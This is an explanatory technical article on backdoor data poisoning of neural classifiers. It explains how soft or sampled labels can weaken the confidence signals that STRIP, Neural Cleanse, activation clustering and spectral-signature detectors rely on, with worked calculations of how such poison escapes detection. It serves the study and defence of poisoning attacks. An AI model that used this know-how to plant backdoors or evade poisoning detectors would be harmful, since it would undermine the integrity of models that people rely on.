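# Backdoor poisoning with soft labels and why statistical detection misses it

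## Backdoor poisoning, label types and the ways poisoned samples are detected

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model during training. The model classifies ordinary inputs correctly, but it assigns inputs containing a certain pattern, the trigger, to a class chosen by the attacker, the target class. A trigger can be as small as one bright pixel in the corner of an image or as plain as a sticker on a road sign. In the most common form of the attack, data poisoning, the attacker adds altered samples to the training set, and the model learns the rule through ordinary training. Usually every altered sample is labeled with the target class. A smaller group of attacks spreads the labels of the altered samples over several classes, and these attacks evade several of the statistical tests that detect the usual kind.

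### The standard recipe

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, set out the recipe from which most later work starts. They imagined a customer who lacks the computing power to train a neural network and hands the job to an outside firm. The customer gets trained weights back and accepts them if the network reaches a required accuracy on validation images that the firm has never seen. A dishonest firm can then proceed as follows:

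1. It picks a random share of the training images.
2. It copies them and adds the trigger to each copy.
3. It gives every copy the label of the target class, whatever the image shows.
4. It adds the copies to the training set and trains the network on the mixture.

In this setting, the attacker also trains the model. An attacker who can only supply data relies on the victim to train on it without knowing it is poisoned.

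On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a source digit with a different target digit, using a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for an honestly trained network, and at least 99.91% of triggered images got the attacker's label. On American traffic signs, with a yellow square as the trigger, the backdoored network classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the honestly trained network. The customer's check doesn't reveal the backdoor because the validation set contains no triggered images.

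The false label makes the network learn the trigger. *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* (Peng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) explains that a triggered copy looks almost the same as its original but has a different label, so the network has to rely on the trigger to tell the two apart. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) tested adding the trigger only to images that already belonged to the target class, without changing their labels. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. The network could classify those images by their content, so it gained little from learning the trigger.

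Dirty-label poisoning uses false labels, while clean-label poisoning keeps labels plausible. Dirty-label poisoning works well, but the false labels can make it detectable. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images and ran it over a training set of 50,000, of which they had poisoned 100. Of the 300 or so images whose labels the classifier rated least likely, about 20 were poisoned, whereas a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. Their clean-label attack avoids this kind of detection by slightly distorting images of the target class, which makes the content hard to classify, so the network relies on the trigger instead. Attacks that spread labels don't fit neatly into either category, because some of their triggered images can keep their true labels while others get false ones.

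### Measuring an attack

The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on untouched test inputs, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Suppose a training set has 50,000 images in ten classes and the attacker alters 500 of them. The poisoning rate is then 1%. The test set has 1,000 images of each class. If the model classifies 9,300 of the 10,000 correctly, its clean accuracy is 93%. The tester then adds the trigger to the 9,000 test images outside the target class. If the model assigns 8,820 of them to the target class, the attack success rate is 98%.

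Definitions of the success rate differ on whether to count the 1,000 images that already belong to the target class. Tsipras and colleagues exclude them, whereas *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), uses a formula that includes the whole test set. The choice hardly matters for an attack that nearly always works, but it does for a weaker one. If the trigger works on half of the other 9,000 images, the success rate is 50% by the first definition and can reach 55% by the second. Under the second definition, a model without a backdoor also has a success rate of about 10%.

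The poisoning rate an attacker needs varies widely with the task and the trigger. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues exceeded 90% attack success against a face-recognition system with about 50 poisoned samples beside some 600,000 clean ones, a rate of less than 0.01%. Other experimenters have used 10% or more, so comparing the rates in two papers does not by itself show which attack is stronger.

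### Hard, soft and sampled labels

A classifier with C classes outputs C probabilities, and training compares them with a label of the same length. A hard label has a 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, as in (0, 0, 1, 0). A soft label gives each class a probability, as in (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1). The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy, −Σ q log p, where the sum is over classes, q is the label and p is the model's output. It is lowest when the output equals the label, so training on a hard label pushes the probability of one class towards 1, while training on a soft label pushes the output towards the probabilities in that label.

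Label smoothing is a common and innocent use of soft labels. It mixes the hard label y with the uniform distribution over the C classes:

$$\hat{y} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

Practitioners use label smoothing to keep models from becoming overconfident. With ten classes and a smoothing parameter of α = 0.1, the labeled class gets a probability of 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01.

Peng and colleagues point out that most tasks do not accept vectors as labels, but an attacker can imitate a soft label with many hard-labeled copies of the same image. In their two-class example, an attacker who wants the soft label (0.4, 0.6) can repeat the triggered image many times and label 40% of the copies with the first class and 60% with the second. This should have the same effect because cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the average loss over the copies equals the loss on the soft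 label. With a sampled label of this kind, each copy has an ordinary hard label, and the proportions appear only across many copies.

Whether a training pipeline accepts hard or soft labels depends on where the labels come from. Crowd annotation yields hard labels because workers pick a class for each image. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk annotated the more than 14 million images of ImageNet this way. Knowledge distillation accepts probability vectors because it trains a student model on the output probabilities of a teacher model. Label smoothing also produces probability vectors, but the party that runs the training computes them from hard labels, so an outside data supplier cannot submit its own.

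Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, study an attacker who corrupts only the labels and leaves the images unchanged. The corrupted label must be one of the classes in their crowd-annotation scenario, but can be any vector of non-negative numbers that sum to one in their distillation scenario. Label Smoothing Poisoning, the attack in *LSP Framework* (2024), is at the other extreme because its algorithm includes the training loop. It adds the trigger to the poisoned images, computes a smoothed label for the target class, and updates the model on the result. Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, an insider who slips samples into the data and knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set.

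| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of data, or an insider in the data team | Some images and their labels | Hard or sampled |
| Crowd annotator | Labels only | Hard |
| Provider of a teacher model | Labels only, through the teacher's outputs | Soft |
| Firm that runs the training | Images, labels, training procedure and weights | Any |

### Where defenders look

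The defender's options depend on the same division of control. A company that collects data and trains its own model can search the training set, delete suspicious samples and retrain, which is called sanitisation. Defences of this type include activation clustering, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), spectral signatures, SPECTRE and Deep k-NN. A customer who bought a finished model has no training set to search, because a dishonest trainer is unlikely to supply the poisoned samples. That customer can examine the trained model, as Neural Cleanse does, or screen each input as it arrives, as STRIP does. Neural Cleanse takes considerable computation but gives a result before deployment. STRIP takes little computation but can raise an alarm only once an attacker has used the trigger.

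### STRIP: blending an input with other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) detects triggers using the property that makes them useful, which is that they work on any image. If a triggered image still gets the target class after another picture is laid over it, that reveals the trigger. In the paper's example, a handwritten 8 was blended with other digits, and the network's predictions varied with the digit added. When the trigger was put on the 8 and the blends were repeated, the network predicted 7, the target class, every time.

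For each incoming image, STRIP makes N blends with randomly drawn clean images and feeds them to the model. It computes the Shannon entropy of each output, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the M classes, and takes the average:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here y with indices n and i is the probability that the model assigns to class i on blend n. The entropy is 0 when one class gets all the probability and 3.32 bits when ten classes get equal probabilities. The defender computes H for many clean images, fits a normal distribution to the values, and sets the threshold so that, for example, 1% of clean images fall below it. The defender then treats any input below the threshold as triggered.

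Gao and colleagues describe STRIP as measuring how much the predicted class varies from blend to blend, but its formula takes the entropy within each prediction, so it mostly detects confidence. If the model assigned a clean image's blends to ten different digits, each with full certainty, the image would score close to 0 and raise a false alarm. The test presumably works because the model's prediction is usually uncertain for a blend of two objects but confident when the blend contains a trigger learned from hard labels.

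In STRIP's experiments, the model was far more confident on triggered images than on clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029 for one of the triggers, and the highest among 2,000 triggered images was below 0.00000001. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, STRIP missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or on German traffic signs, and it missed 1.85% of the digits with a square trigger. On the traffic signs, ten blends per image were enough, and checking an input took about 6 milliseconds.

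Gao and colleagues concede that the test is ineffective against a trigger that works only on images of certain classes. They also built an attack against their own method. Besides the usual poisoned images, they added blends of those images with clean ones to the training set and gave each blend a random label. The attack success rate stayed at 99.95%, and triggered and clean inputs now had similar entropies. However, the clean inputs all had entropies above 3.0, when a mean of about 1.1 would have been normal, so a defender who checked them would have noticed the attack.

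### Neural Cleanse: searching for a small trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses only the trained model and a set of clean images. The idea is that a backdoor creates a shortcut to its target class. Getting the model to classify images of every other class as "cat" normally requires changing many pixels, but if "cat" is the backdoor's target class, a change the size of the trigger is enough. The defender does not know the trigger or the target class, so the method searches, for each class in turn, for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images of the other classes to it.

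The patch consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1 the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0 the image stays as it was:

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot \Delta$$

For a candidate class y<sub>t</sub>, the method then minimises over the clean images x

$$\ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

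The first term is the cross-entropy between the candidate class and the model's output f on the patched image, and it falls as the model assigns a higher probability to that class. The second is the L1 norm of the mask (the sum of its entries), which penalises large patches. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that the patch still moves more than 99% of the images into the candidate class.

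The search yields one mask size per class, and an outlier test compares them. Each class's score is the distance of its mask size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. The method treats a class as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2. For example, if the median mask size is 80 and the median distance is 10, a class with a mask size of 15 scores 65 / 14.8, or 4.4, and is flagged.

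Wang and colleagues tested this method on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. The method also identified the correct target class each time, but in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes it wrongly flagged 23 others. Searching all the classes in that model took 5.2 hours. On MNIST, the recovered patch was in the same place as the real trigger but slightly smaller, with a mask norm of 12 compared with the trigger's 16.

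### The assumption the tests share

Peng and colleagues observe that most defences rely on a backdoored model overfitting its trigger and responding to it with unusual confidence. STRIP works only if that confidence persists when the triggered input is blended with other inputs. Neural Cleanse depends on it because a small patch must be enough to make the cross-entropy term small. Methods that search the training set similarly rely on the poisoned samples in a class resembling one another and differing from the rest.

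An attacker doesn't need such high confidence, because the model outputs whichever class has the highest probability, and 0.6 is enough for that. If the blends of a triggered image all gave 0.6 to the target class and 0.4 to one other, the entropy would be 0.97 bits. That is the mean Gao and colleagues measured for clean images in one of their CIFAR-10 models, and it is far above the threshold of 0.28. For Neural Cleanse, a trigger that yields 0.6 leaves a cross-entropy of 0.51, compared with 0.01 for one that yields 0.99. The search can then lower its loss by enlarging the patch. If the mask in the example above grew from 15 to 55, the score would drop from 4.4 to 1.7 and the class would be judged clean. Hard labels push the model away from this middle range of probabilities, but an attacker can aim for it with soft labels, or with sampled labels in the right proportions.

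## How soft labels change gradients, features and outlier scores

The last step of a neural-network classifier is simple. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, the latent features h. The last layer holds a weight vector w<sub>c</sub> and a constant b<sub>c</sub> for each class c. From these it computes a score for the class, the logit z<sub>c</sub>, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

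$$z_c = w_c\cdot h + b_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This computation does not use the label. The label enters training only through the loss, so a soft label affects the model only by changing the gradients of the loss.

### The gradient at the logits and at the features

Putting the softmax into the cross-entropy, and using the fact that the entries of the label q sum to one, gives

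$$L = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_c q_c z_c$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to z<sub>c</sub> is p<sub>c</sub>, and that of the second is q<sub>c</sub>. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - q_c$$

The same formula appears in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), the paper that introduced label smoothing. Since the logits depend on the features through the weight vectors, the chain rule gives the gradient at the features:

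$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_c (p_c - q_c)\, w_c$$

Training moves against the gradient. It pulls the features towards the weight vectors of classes whose probability is still below the label's entry, and away from those whose probability is above it. For a hard label naming the target class t, the direction of movement simplifies to

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_{c\neq t} p_c\,(w_t - w_c)$$

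With a hard label, each term points from another class towards the target class, and its coefficient is never zero because softmax probabilities are always positive. With a soft label that has no zero entries, the coefficients p<sub>c</sub> − q<sub>c</sub> are all zero when the output matches the label.

Training changes an image's features only by adjusting the weights of the earlier layers, which also changes the features of other images. Triggered images from many classes have little in common except the trigger, so an adjustment that works for all of them makes the features respond to the trigger.

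### The logit gap and the loss floor

The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. When the output matches the label, the logit gap between the target class and class c is therefore

$$z_t - z_c = \ln\frac{q_t}{q_c}$$

The logit gap that minimizes cross-entropy is infinite for a hard label, so training keeps widening the gap, though ever more slowly. For a soft label the gap is finite, and the loss there equals the label's entropy, −Σ q ln q, which is the lowest loss any network can reach on that sample.

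Take two classes and a label of 0.6 for the target class and 0.4 for the other. The gap is ln 1.5, or 0.41, and the floor is 0.67 nats. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is p<sub>t</sub> − q<sub>t</sub>, and training widens the gap while the slope is negative:

| Logit gap | Probability of the target class | Slope with a hard label | Slope with the label 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
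| 0.41 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.05 | +0.35 |
| 6 | 0.998 | −0.002 | +0.40 |

Beyond 0.41, the soft label pushes the gap to shrink. This push is weak at first, but past a gap of ln 4, or 1.39, it is stronger than the hard label's push to widen the gap. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains this by splitting the smoothed loss into the ordinary hard-label loss and a penalty proportional to the gaps. In the example, the penalty is 0.4 times the gap. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) instead uses a symmetric penalty, which is smallest at a gap of zero and grows in both directions. With this split, the hard-label loss in the example has a weight of only 0.2.

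With ten classes, the attacker can give 0.6 to the target class and split the other 0.4 evenly among the remaining nine, about 0.044 each. The logit gap between the target class and each other class is then ln 13.5, or 2.60, and the lowest possible loss is 1.55 nats. The model is as confident in the target class as before, but the gap is larger because each other class has a small share, so a logit gap is hard to interpret without knowing the number of classes.

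Networks reach these gaps in practice, at least on ordinary data. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) derives the same kind of formula for label smoothing and compares it with two networks trained on ImageNet, one with smoothing and one without. With 1,000 classes and 0.1 of the probability spread over the wrong ones, the formula gives a gap of 9.1. On validation images, the smoothed network's gaps centred on that value and had fewer extremes than the other network's. All of the smoothed network's training images had smoothed labels, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when 1% of the images have soft labels and the rest have hard ones.

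### Sampled labels: the same average, more noise

An attacker who can submit only hard labels draws each label at random from q. The gradient at the logit for class c is then p<sub>c</sub> − Y<sub>c</sub>, where Y<sub>c</sub> is 1 if class c is drawn, which happens with probability q<sub>c</sub>, and 0 otherwise. This gradient has variance q<sub>c</sub>(1 − q<sub>c</sub>) and average p<sub>c</sub> − q<sub>c</sub>, which is the gradient the soft label q would give. The averages also match the soft-label gradients at the features and at every weight, because all these gradients are linear in the label. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture* describes label smoothing in the same way, as keeping the true label most of the time, sometimes replacing it with a random one, and training on the average.

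Sampling the label adds considerable variance to the gradient. Suppose the model already gives the target class the label's probability of 0.6. The vector label then produces no gradient, while a sampled label produces −0.4 at the target logit in 60% of cases and +0.6 in the other 40%, a standard deviation of 0.49. These gradients cancel over many samples, but if 500 of 50,500 training images carry the trigger, a batch of 128 contains only about 1.3 of them on average.

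Individual samples also stand out by their loss. At the ten-class optimum, a triggered image has a loss of 0.51 if it drew the target label and 3.11 if it drew another label. A clean image that the model classifies with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.01. A defence that ranks training samples by loss could therefore pick out the triggered images with non-target labels, even though the average loss is exactly at its minimum.

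The argument for this equivalence also relies on identical inputs. Peng and colleagues use repeated copies of one image, for which the algebra is exact because a network must give every copy the same output and so cannot fit contradictory labels. If an attacker instead gives one sampled label to each of 500 different images, a large network can memorise each image's label and bring the loss on all of them close to zero. The loss floor then no longer holds, and the algebra does not determine how the model will respond to the trigger on a new image.

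### Why a few hundred samples can be enough

The averages say nothing yet about why 1% of the data should have much influence on the features. The most recent account comes from Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, who solve a small model exactly. Their data form two Gaussian clouds, one per class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a trigger of strength α and flips their labels. The learner is a single neuron with a linear part and a quadratic part:

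$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c$$

The target class has the label −1, so without the quadratic part, poisoning tilts the weights w against the trigger direction by an amount proportional to πα. Adding the trigger moves an input a distance α along the trigger direction, which lowers the output in proportion to πα². With the quadratic part, and with u pointing along the trigger, the poisoned points give β a size proportional to πα². Adding the trigger to an input multiplies this by α², so the change in output grows as πα⁴.

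To keep the success rate fixed as π shrinks, an attacker has to raise α in proportion to π<sup>−1/2</sup> against the linear model, but only in proportion to π<sup>−1/4</sup> against the model with a learned feature. An attacker who uses a hundredth as many poisoned samples therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model and about three times as strong against the other. In both cases the damage to clean accuracy is only of order π².

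Seddik and Seddik checked these laws on synthetic data and on Gaussian clouds fitted to three image sets. On the MNIST clouds, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack success rate was 97% with the learned feature and 15% without it. They also trained a neural network in two regimes, one where its features adapt and one where they stay nearly frozen. At every poisoning rate, the attack needed a weaker trigger when the features adapted. They propose that the result explains an earlier finding that the number of documents needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as the training corpus grows.

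The exact results depend on simplifying assumptions. Seddik and Seddik fix u along the trigger. When they instead trained all the parameters by gradient descent, u's overlap with the trigger reached between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum. They also use hard labels, and squared error instead of cross-entropy. With squared error, the solution depends on the labels only through their averages, so sampled and vector labels would lead to the same neuron given unlimited data. How much a label of 0.6 raises the required trigger strength in a deep network is still unknown.

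### Activation clustering

If the features respond strongly to the trigger, a defender can look for that response. Methods that do this assume latent separability, meaning that the poisoned and clean samples of one class form distinct groups in the latent features. Attacks from 2023 were designed to break this assumption.

Chen and colleagues based activation clustering on the idea that a network puts poisoned and clean images in the same class for different reasons. For example, a poisoned stop sign in the speed-limit class has the features of a stop sign plus the trigger, while the clean images have those of a speed-limit sign. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, records the last hidden layer's activations for every training sample, and analyzes each class separately. Independent component analysis, which finds statistically independent directions in data, reduces each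 sample's activations to about ten numbers. K-means then splits the class into two clusters.

Because k-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, the defender needs a second test, and Chen and colleagues offer three:

- Retrain without one cluster and let the new model classify it. If more of the removed samples go to some other class than to their own label, the cluster is suspicious.
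- Compare the sizes. Clean classes split roughly in half, at worst 70 to 30, so a very small cluster is suspicious.
- Compute the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

With hard labels and 10% of the data poisoned, clustering the network's activations separated poisoned from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so training makes the poison detectable. On traffic signs, accuracy was 100% when 15% or 33% of a class was poisoned. At 10% or less, Chen and colleagues could not get the traffic-sign backdoor to work.

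Their tests for deciding which cluster is poisoned gave less clear results. Two of the ten poisoned classes had silhouette scores of 0.10 and 0.09, within the range of the clean classes, and Chen and colleagues preferred the retraining test. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls the tests unreliable for backdoor attacks in general.

### Spectral signatures

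A second method ranks the samples of a class by how far they lie along a single direction. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proceed as follows:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data and compute the features of every training sample.
2. For each class, subtract the class's mean feature vector from the features of its samples.
3. Find the top singular vector v of the resulting matrix, which is the direction in which the class varies most.
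4. Give each sample an outlier score, the square of its centred features' component along v.
5. Delete the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones.
6. Retrain from scratch on what remains.

The method works if the poison determines v. Let ε be the share of poisoned samples in the class, and let Δ be the difference between the mean features of the poisoned and the clean group. The covariance of the whole class is

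$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the two means. If this variance is large compared with the natural variation of the features, v points roughly along that line, and the poisoned samples get high scores.

Tran and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. A sufficient condition for separating them is

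$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Clean and poisoned samples count as separated if some cut-off wrongly flags less than a share ε of the clean samples and misses less than a share ε of the poisoned ones. The lemma covers whole distributions. For a large enough finite training set, the appendix gives 10σ²/ε. Tran and colleagues call the constants somewhat arbitrary. The form of the bound matters more, because it means that the rarer the poison is in a class, the farther its features must lie from the rest before the guarantee applies.

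### Five hundred triggered images among 50,000

In this example, a training set has ten classes of 5,000 images each, and the attacker adds 500 triggered images taken from the nine non-target classes. The figures below are calculated from the condition rather than measured in an experiment.

| Labels of the triggered images | Triggered share of the target class | Sufficient squared gap | Triggered images in each other class |
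|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 500 of 5,500 (9.1%) | 66σ² | 0 |
| Sampled, 60% target class | 300 of 5,300 (5.7%) | 106σ² | about 22 |
| Vector, 0.6 for the target class | 500 of 5,500 (9.1%) | 66σ² | 0 |

Sampling dilutes the poison in the target class. For the same gap, the variance that the poison adds falls by about 35%, and the distance that guarantees separation rises from 8.1σ to 10.3σ. In each of the other classes, only 22 of 5,022 images (0.44%) are triggered, and that distance is about 37σ. Both methods would probably miss these images. K-means, for instance, would usually reduce its error more by splitting the 5,000 clean images in half than by isolating the 22 triggered ones.

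The attacker gains less from this than it may seem from the numbers. The 200 triggered images in the other classes are not labeled as the target class. If the defender deletes only the 300 that are, the trigger appears in the retraining data with nine different labels, and nothing there links it to the target. A defender who allows for 500 poisoned images still deletes 750 images from the target class. That is 2.5 times the 300 poisoned images that sampling leaves there, compared with 1.5 times the poison with hard labels, so the ranking can be worse and still catch them. In both cases, deleting 750 images from every class removes about 15% of the data.

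The defender can also undo the dilution by grouping the samples by the class that the trained network predicts. Chen and colleagues' pseudocode does this, although they describe grouping by label. If the trigger works on the training images, the network predicts the target class for all 500 poisoned images, whatever label each of them drew, and they again make up 9.1% of that group. This fails if the network has memorised the individual labels, because it then predicts those labels instead.

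Vector labels don't dilute the poison in the target class. A method that works class by class has to assign each sample to one class, and the natural choice is the class with the largest label entry. All 500 poisoned images are then assigned to the target class, so ε stays at 9.1%. The attacker can benefit only if the soft label brings the poisoned features closer to the clean ones, relative to their spread.

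### What happens below the threshold

An attack can fail a sufficient condition for detection and still be detected, as the measurements in *Spectral Signatures* show. In one experiment, adding triggered planes to CIFAR-10's bird class shifted the class's mean features by 6.19. If these were the runs with 500 added images, the gap between the mean features of the planes and the birds was eleven times that, or 68, and its square was about 4,640. The singular values for the clean birds imply a variance σ² of at least 285 in the direction where they vary most. The squared gap was therefore at most 16σ², a quarter of what the condition requires. For cars labeled as cats, the same calculation gives at most 32σ². Yet in the corresponding runs, the deletion step left only 7 of the 500 poisoned images for the planes and none for the cars.

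This is probably because the proof has to cover every distribution with the given variance. If the features are roughly bell-shaped, a squared gap of 16σ² puts the two means four standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them leaves about 2% of each group on the wrong side.

Detection weakened when the network had learned the trigger less well. With a backdoor that had a 74.2% success rate, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained after the deletion step, whereas at most one remained for backdoors above 95% in the main experiments. All of these backdoors used hard labels, so the results only indirectly support the idea that soft labels would hide the poison. The 57 remaining images had little effect. After retraining, the success rate was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network never trained on poisoned data.

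Spectral signatures can also fail when the share of poison is high. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), 100 of the 800 images in the target class (12.5%) were poisoned, and the defender knew which class to search. The method still found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of source and target class, and about half for one pair. The attack uses neither false labels nor a visible trigger in the training images, and its poisoned features hardly separated from the clean ones, so a small Δ can evidently defeat the method even when ε is large.

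Defenders can also use more than the top singular vector. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) tests the spectral signature method on models of program code with several singular vectors, which could help when the poison adds too little variance to determine the first. Researchers are still developing the method for such models, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

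### Whether soft labels bring the features closer

The size of the feature shift depends on where the logit gap starts as well as where it ends. Suppose the model gives clean images their own class with a probability of 0.999. In the two-class case, a clean image of the source class then has a logit gap of −6.9, and a clean image of the target class has one of +6.9. A hard label moves a triggered source image from −6.9 to +6.9. A label of 0.6 for the target class moves it only to 0.41, about half the distance, so the trigger needs to change the features less.

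Spectral signatures and activation clustering, however, compare the triggered image with the other images in the target class. Along the direction w<sub>t</sub> − w<sub>c</sub>, a hard-labeled triggered image can match them perfectly, while one with a soft label stops 6.5 short. The constants in the logits cancel, and this gives a lower bound on the distance between the two means:

$$\|\Delta\| \ge \frac{6.5}{\|w_t - w_c\|}$$

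The soft label thus weakens the strong response to the trigger, but it also makes the model less confident on poisoned images than on clean images of the class. This difference in confidence may be hard to notice if the class contains many ambiguous images, and it may be small compared with the difference caused by the trigger response, but neither possibility follows from the gradients.

Soft labels can change the spread of the features as well as their means. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reports that networks trained with smoothed labels form much tighter clusters in the layer before the classifier, because smoothing pushes each image's features to be equally far from all the wrong classes. If the same happened to triggered images that share one soft label, they would form a compact group in the target class. K-means separates compact groups more easily than scattered ones,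 so uniform smoothing could make the poison easier to find while making the model less confident.

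## Relabelling only some triggered images: the label-smoothed attack of 2022

Peng and colleagues' attack changes the relabelling step of the standard recipe. The attacker still adds the trigger to a share of the training images, but each of these images x gets the target label only with probability p<sub>n</sub>(x), and otherwise keeps its own label. Peng and colleagues choose this probability for each image so that the trained model gives the target class only slightly more probability than any other class.

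The attacker draws one of two possible labels for each image, rather than labeling many copies of it, so the attack works on any dataset that accepts ordinary hard labels.

### Choosing the probability for each image

Let α be the probability that a clean model gives to the target class when it sees the image without the trigger. Let β be the probability that the attacker wants the backdoored model to give to that class when the trigger is present. Peng and colleagues' first theorem relates the two:

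$$\beta = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,p_n$$

The relation follows from treating the image's own label as uncertain. With probability α that label is already the target class, and the attack changes nothing. With probability 1 − α it is some other class, and the attacker then replaces it with the target label with probability p<sub>n</sub>. Solving for p<sub>n</sub> gives

$$p_n = \frac{\beta-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

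Suppose the attacker wants β = 0.6. If the clean model gives the target class zero probability, α is 0 and p<sub>n</sub> is 0.6. If it gives the target class a probability of 0.5, α is 0.5 and p<sub>n</sub> is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2.

The same reasoning shows how low p<sub>n</sub> can go. A rival class to which the clean model gives probability γ keeps (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)γ after poisoning, so the target class wins if

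$$p_n > \frac{\gamma-\alpha}{1-\alpha+\gamma}$$

When the clean model recognises an image with full confidence, γ is 1 and α is 0, so p<sub>n</sub> must exceed 0.5. For an ambiguous image with γ = 0.5 and α = 0.25, p<sub>n</sub> only needs to exceed 0.2.

To compute p<sub>n</sub>, the attacker needs a clean model that estimates α. If that model is confident and correct on most images, α is close to 0 nearly everywhere and p<sub>n</sub> hardly varies, so a constant would work almost as well. Where p<sub>n</sub> varies, it is highest for images that look least like the target class, so the false labels fall most often on images where a person or a trusted classifier would find them least plausible.

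The theorem also assumes that the network learns the proportion of target labels among triggered images rather than memorising each label. Peng and colleagues' measurements support this. With one trigger present, the average probability of the target class on test images was about 50%, whereas it was always close to 100% for the hard-label attack. However, the average would also be 50% if the model were certain of the target class for half of the images and certain of another class for the rest.

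### Several triggers on one image

A target probability just above one half leaves little margin. If the model responds to the trigger slightly less than intended, the image goes back to its own class. Peng and colleagues therefore plant several triggers, each with its own poisoned images and all with the same target class. The attacker can then put more than one of them on an input. Their second theorem gives the expected target probability for k triggers:

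$$\mathbb{E}[\beta_k] = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\left[1-(1-p_n)^k\right]$$

If an image went through all k attacks, it would escape the target label only if every one of the k draws left its label alone, which happens with probability (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>k</sup>. For the two images in the example above, the formula gives these values:

| Triggers on the image | Target probability, α = 0 and p<sub>n</sub> = 0.6 | Target probability, α = 0.5 and p<sub>n</sub> = 0.2 |
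|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

This lets the attacker choose the model's confidence at the time of use, by adding or leaving out triggers.

The formula describes how images are labeled, and a network may not follow it on inputs unlike its training data. If the attacker draws four separate random samples of 1% from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, only about 30 images will carry two triggers and probably none will carry three, so the network has to extrapolate from single triggers to combinations.

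The model could, for instance, add up the triggers' effects on the logit gap. In the two-class example of the previous section, one trigger with a label of 0.6 moves the gap from −6.9 to 0.41. A second shift of the same size would move the gap to 7.7 and raise the target probability to 0.9995, whereas the theorem predicts 0.84. Peng and colleagues found that the probability generally rose with the number of triggers but in most cases stayed well below 100%. This suggests that the effects do not simply add up, but it doesn't confirm the theorem's exact formula.

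### The experiments

Peng and colleagues tested the attack on four image sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs of GTSRB, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The victim networks were of common types, such as a ResNet-18 for the faces. On each set they tried three kinds of trigger, with four variants of each:

- BadNet, a small checkerboard in one of the four corners.
- SIG, a faint wave pattern over the whole image, at one of four frequencies.
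- WaNet, a slight warping of the image, with one of four warping fields. Peng and colleagues left out a part of the original WaNet method that requires control of the training process, so their attacker only supplies data.

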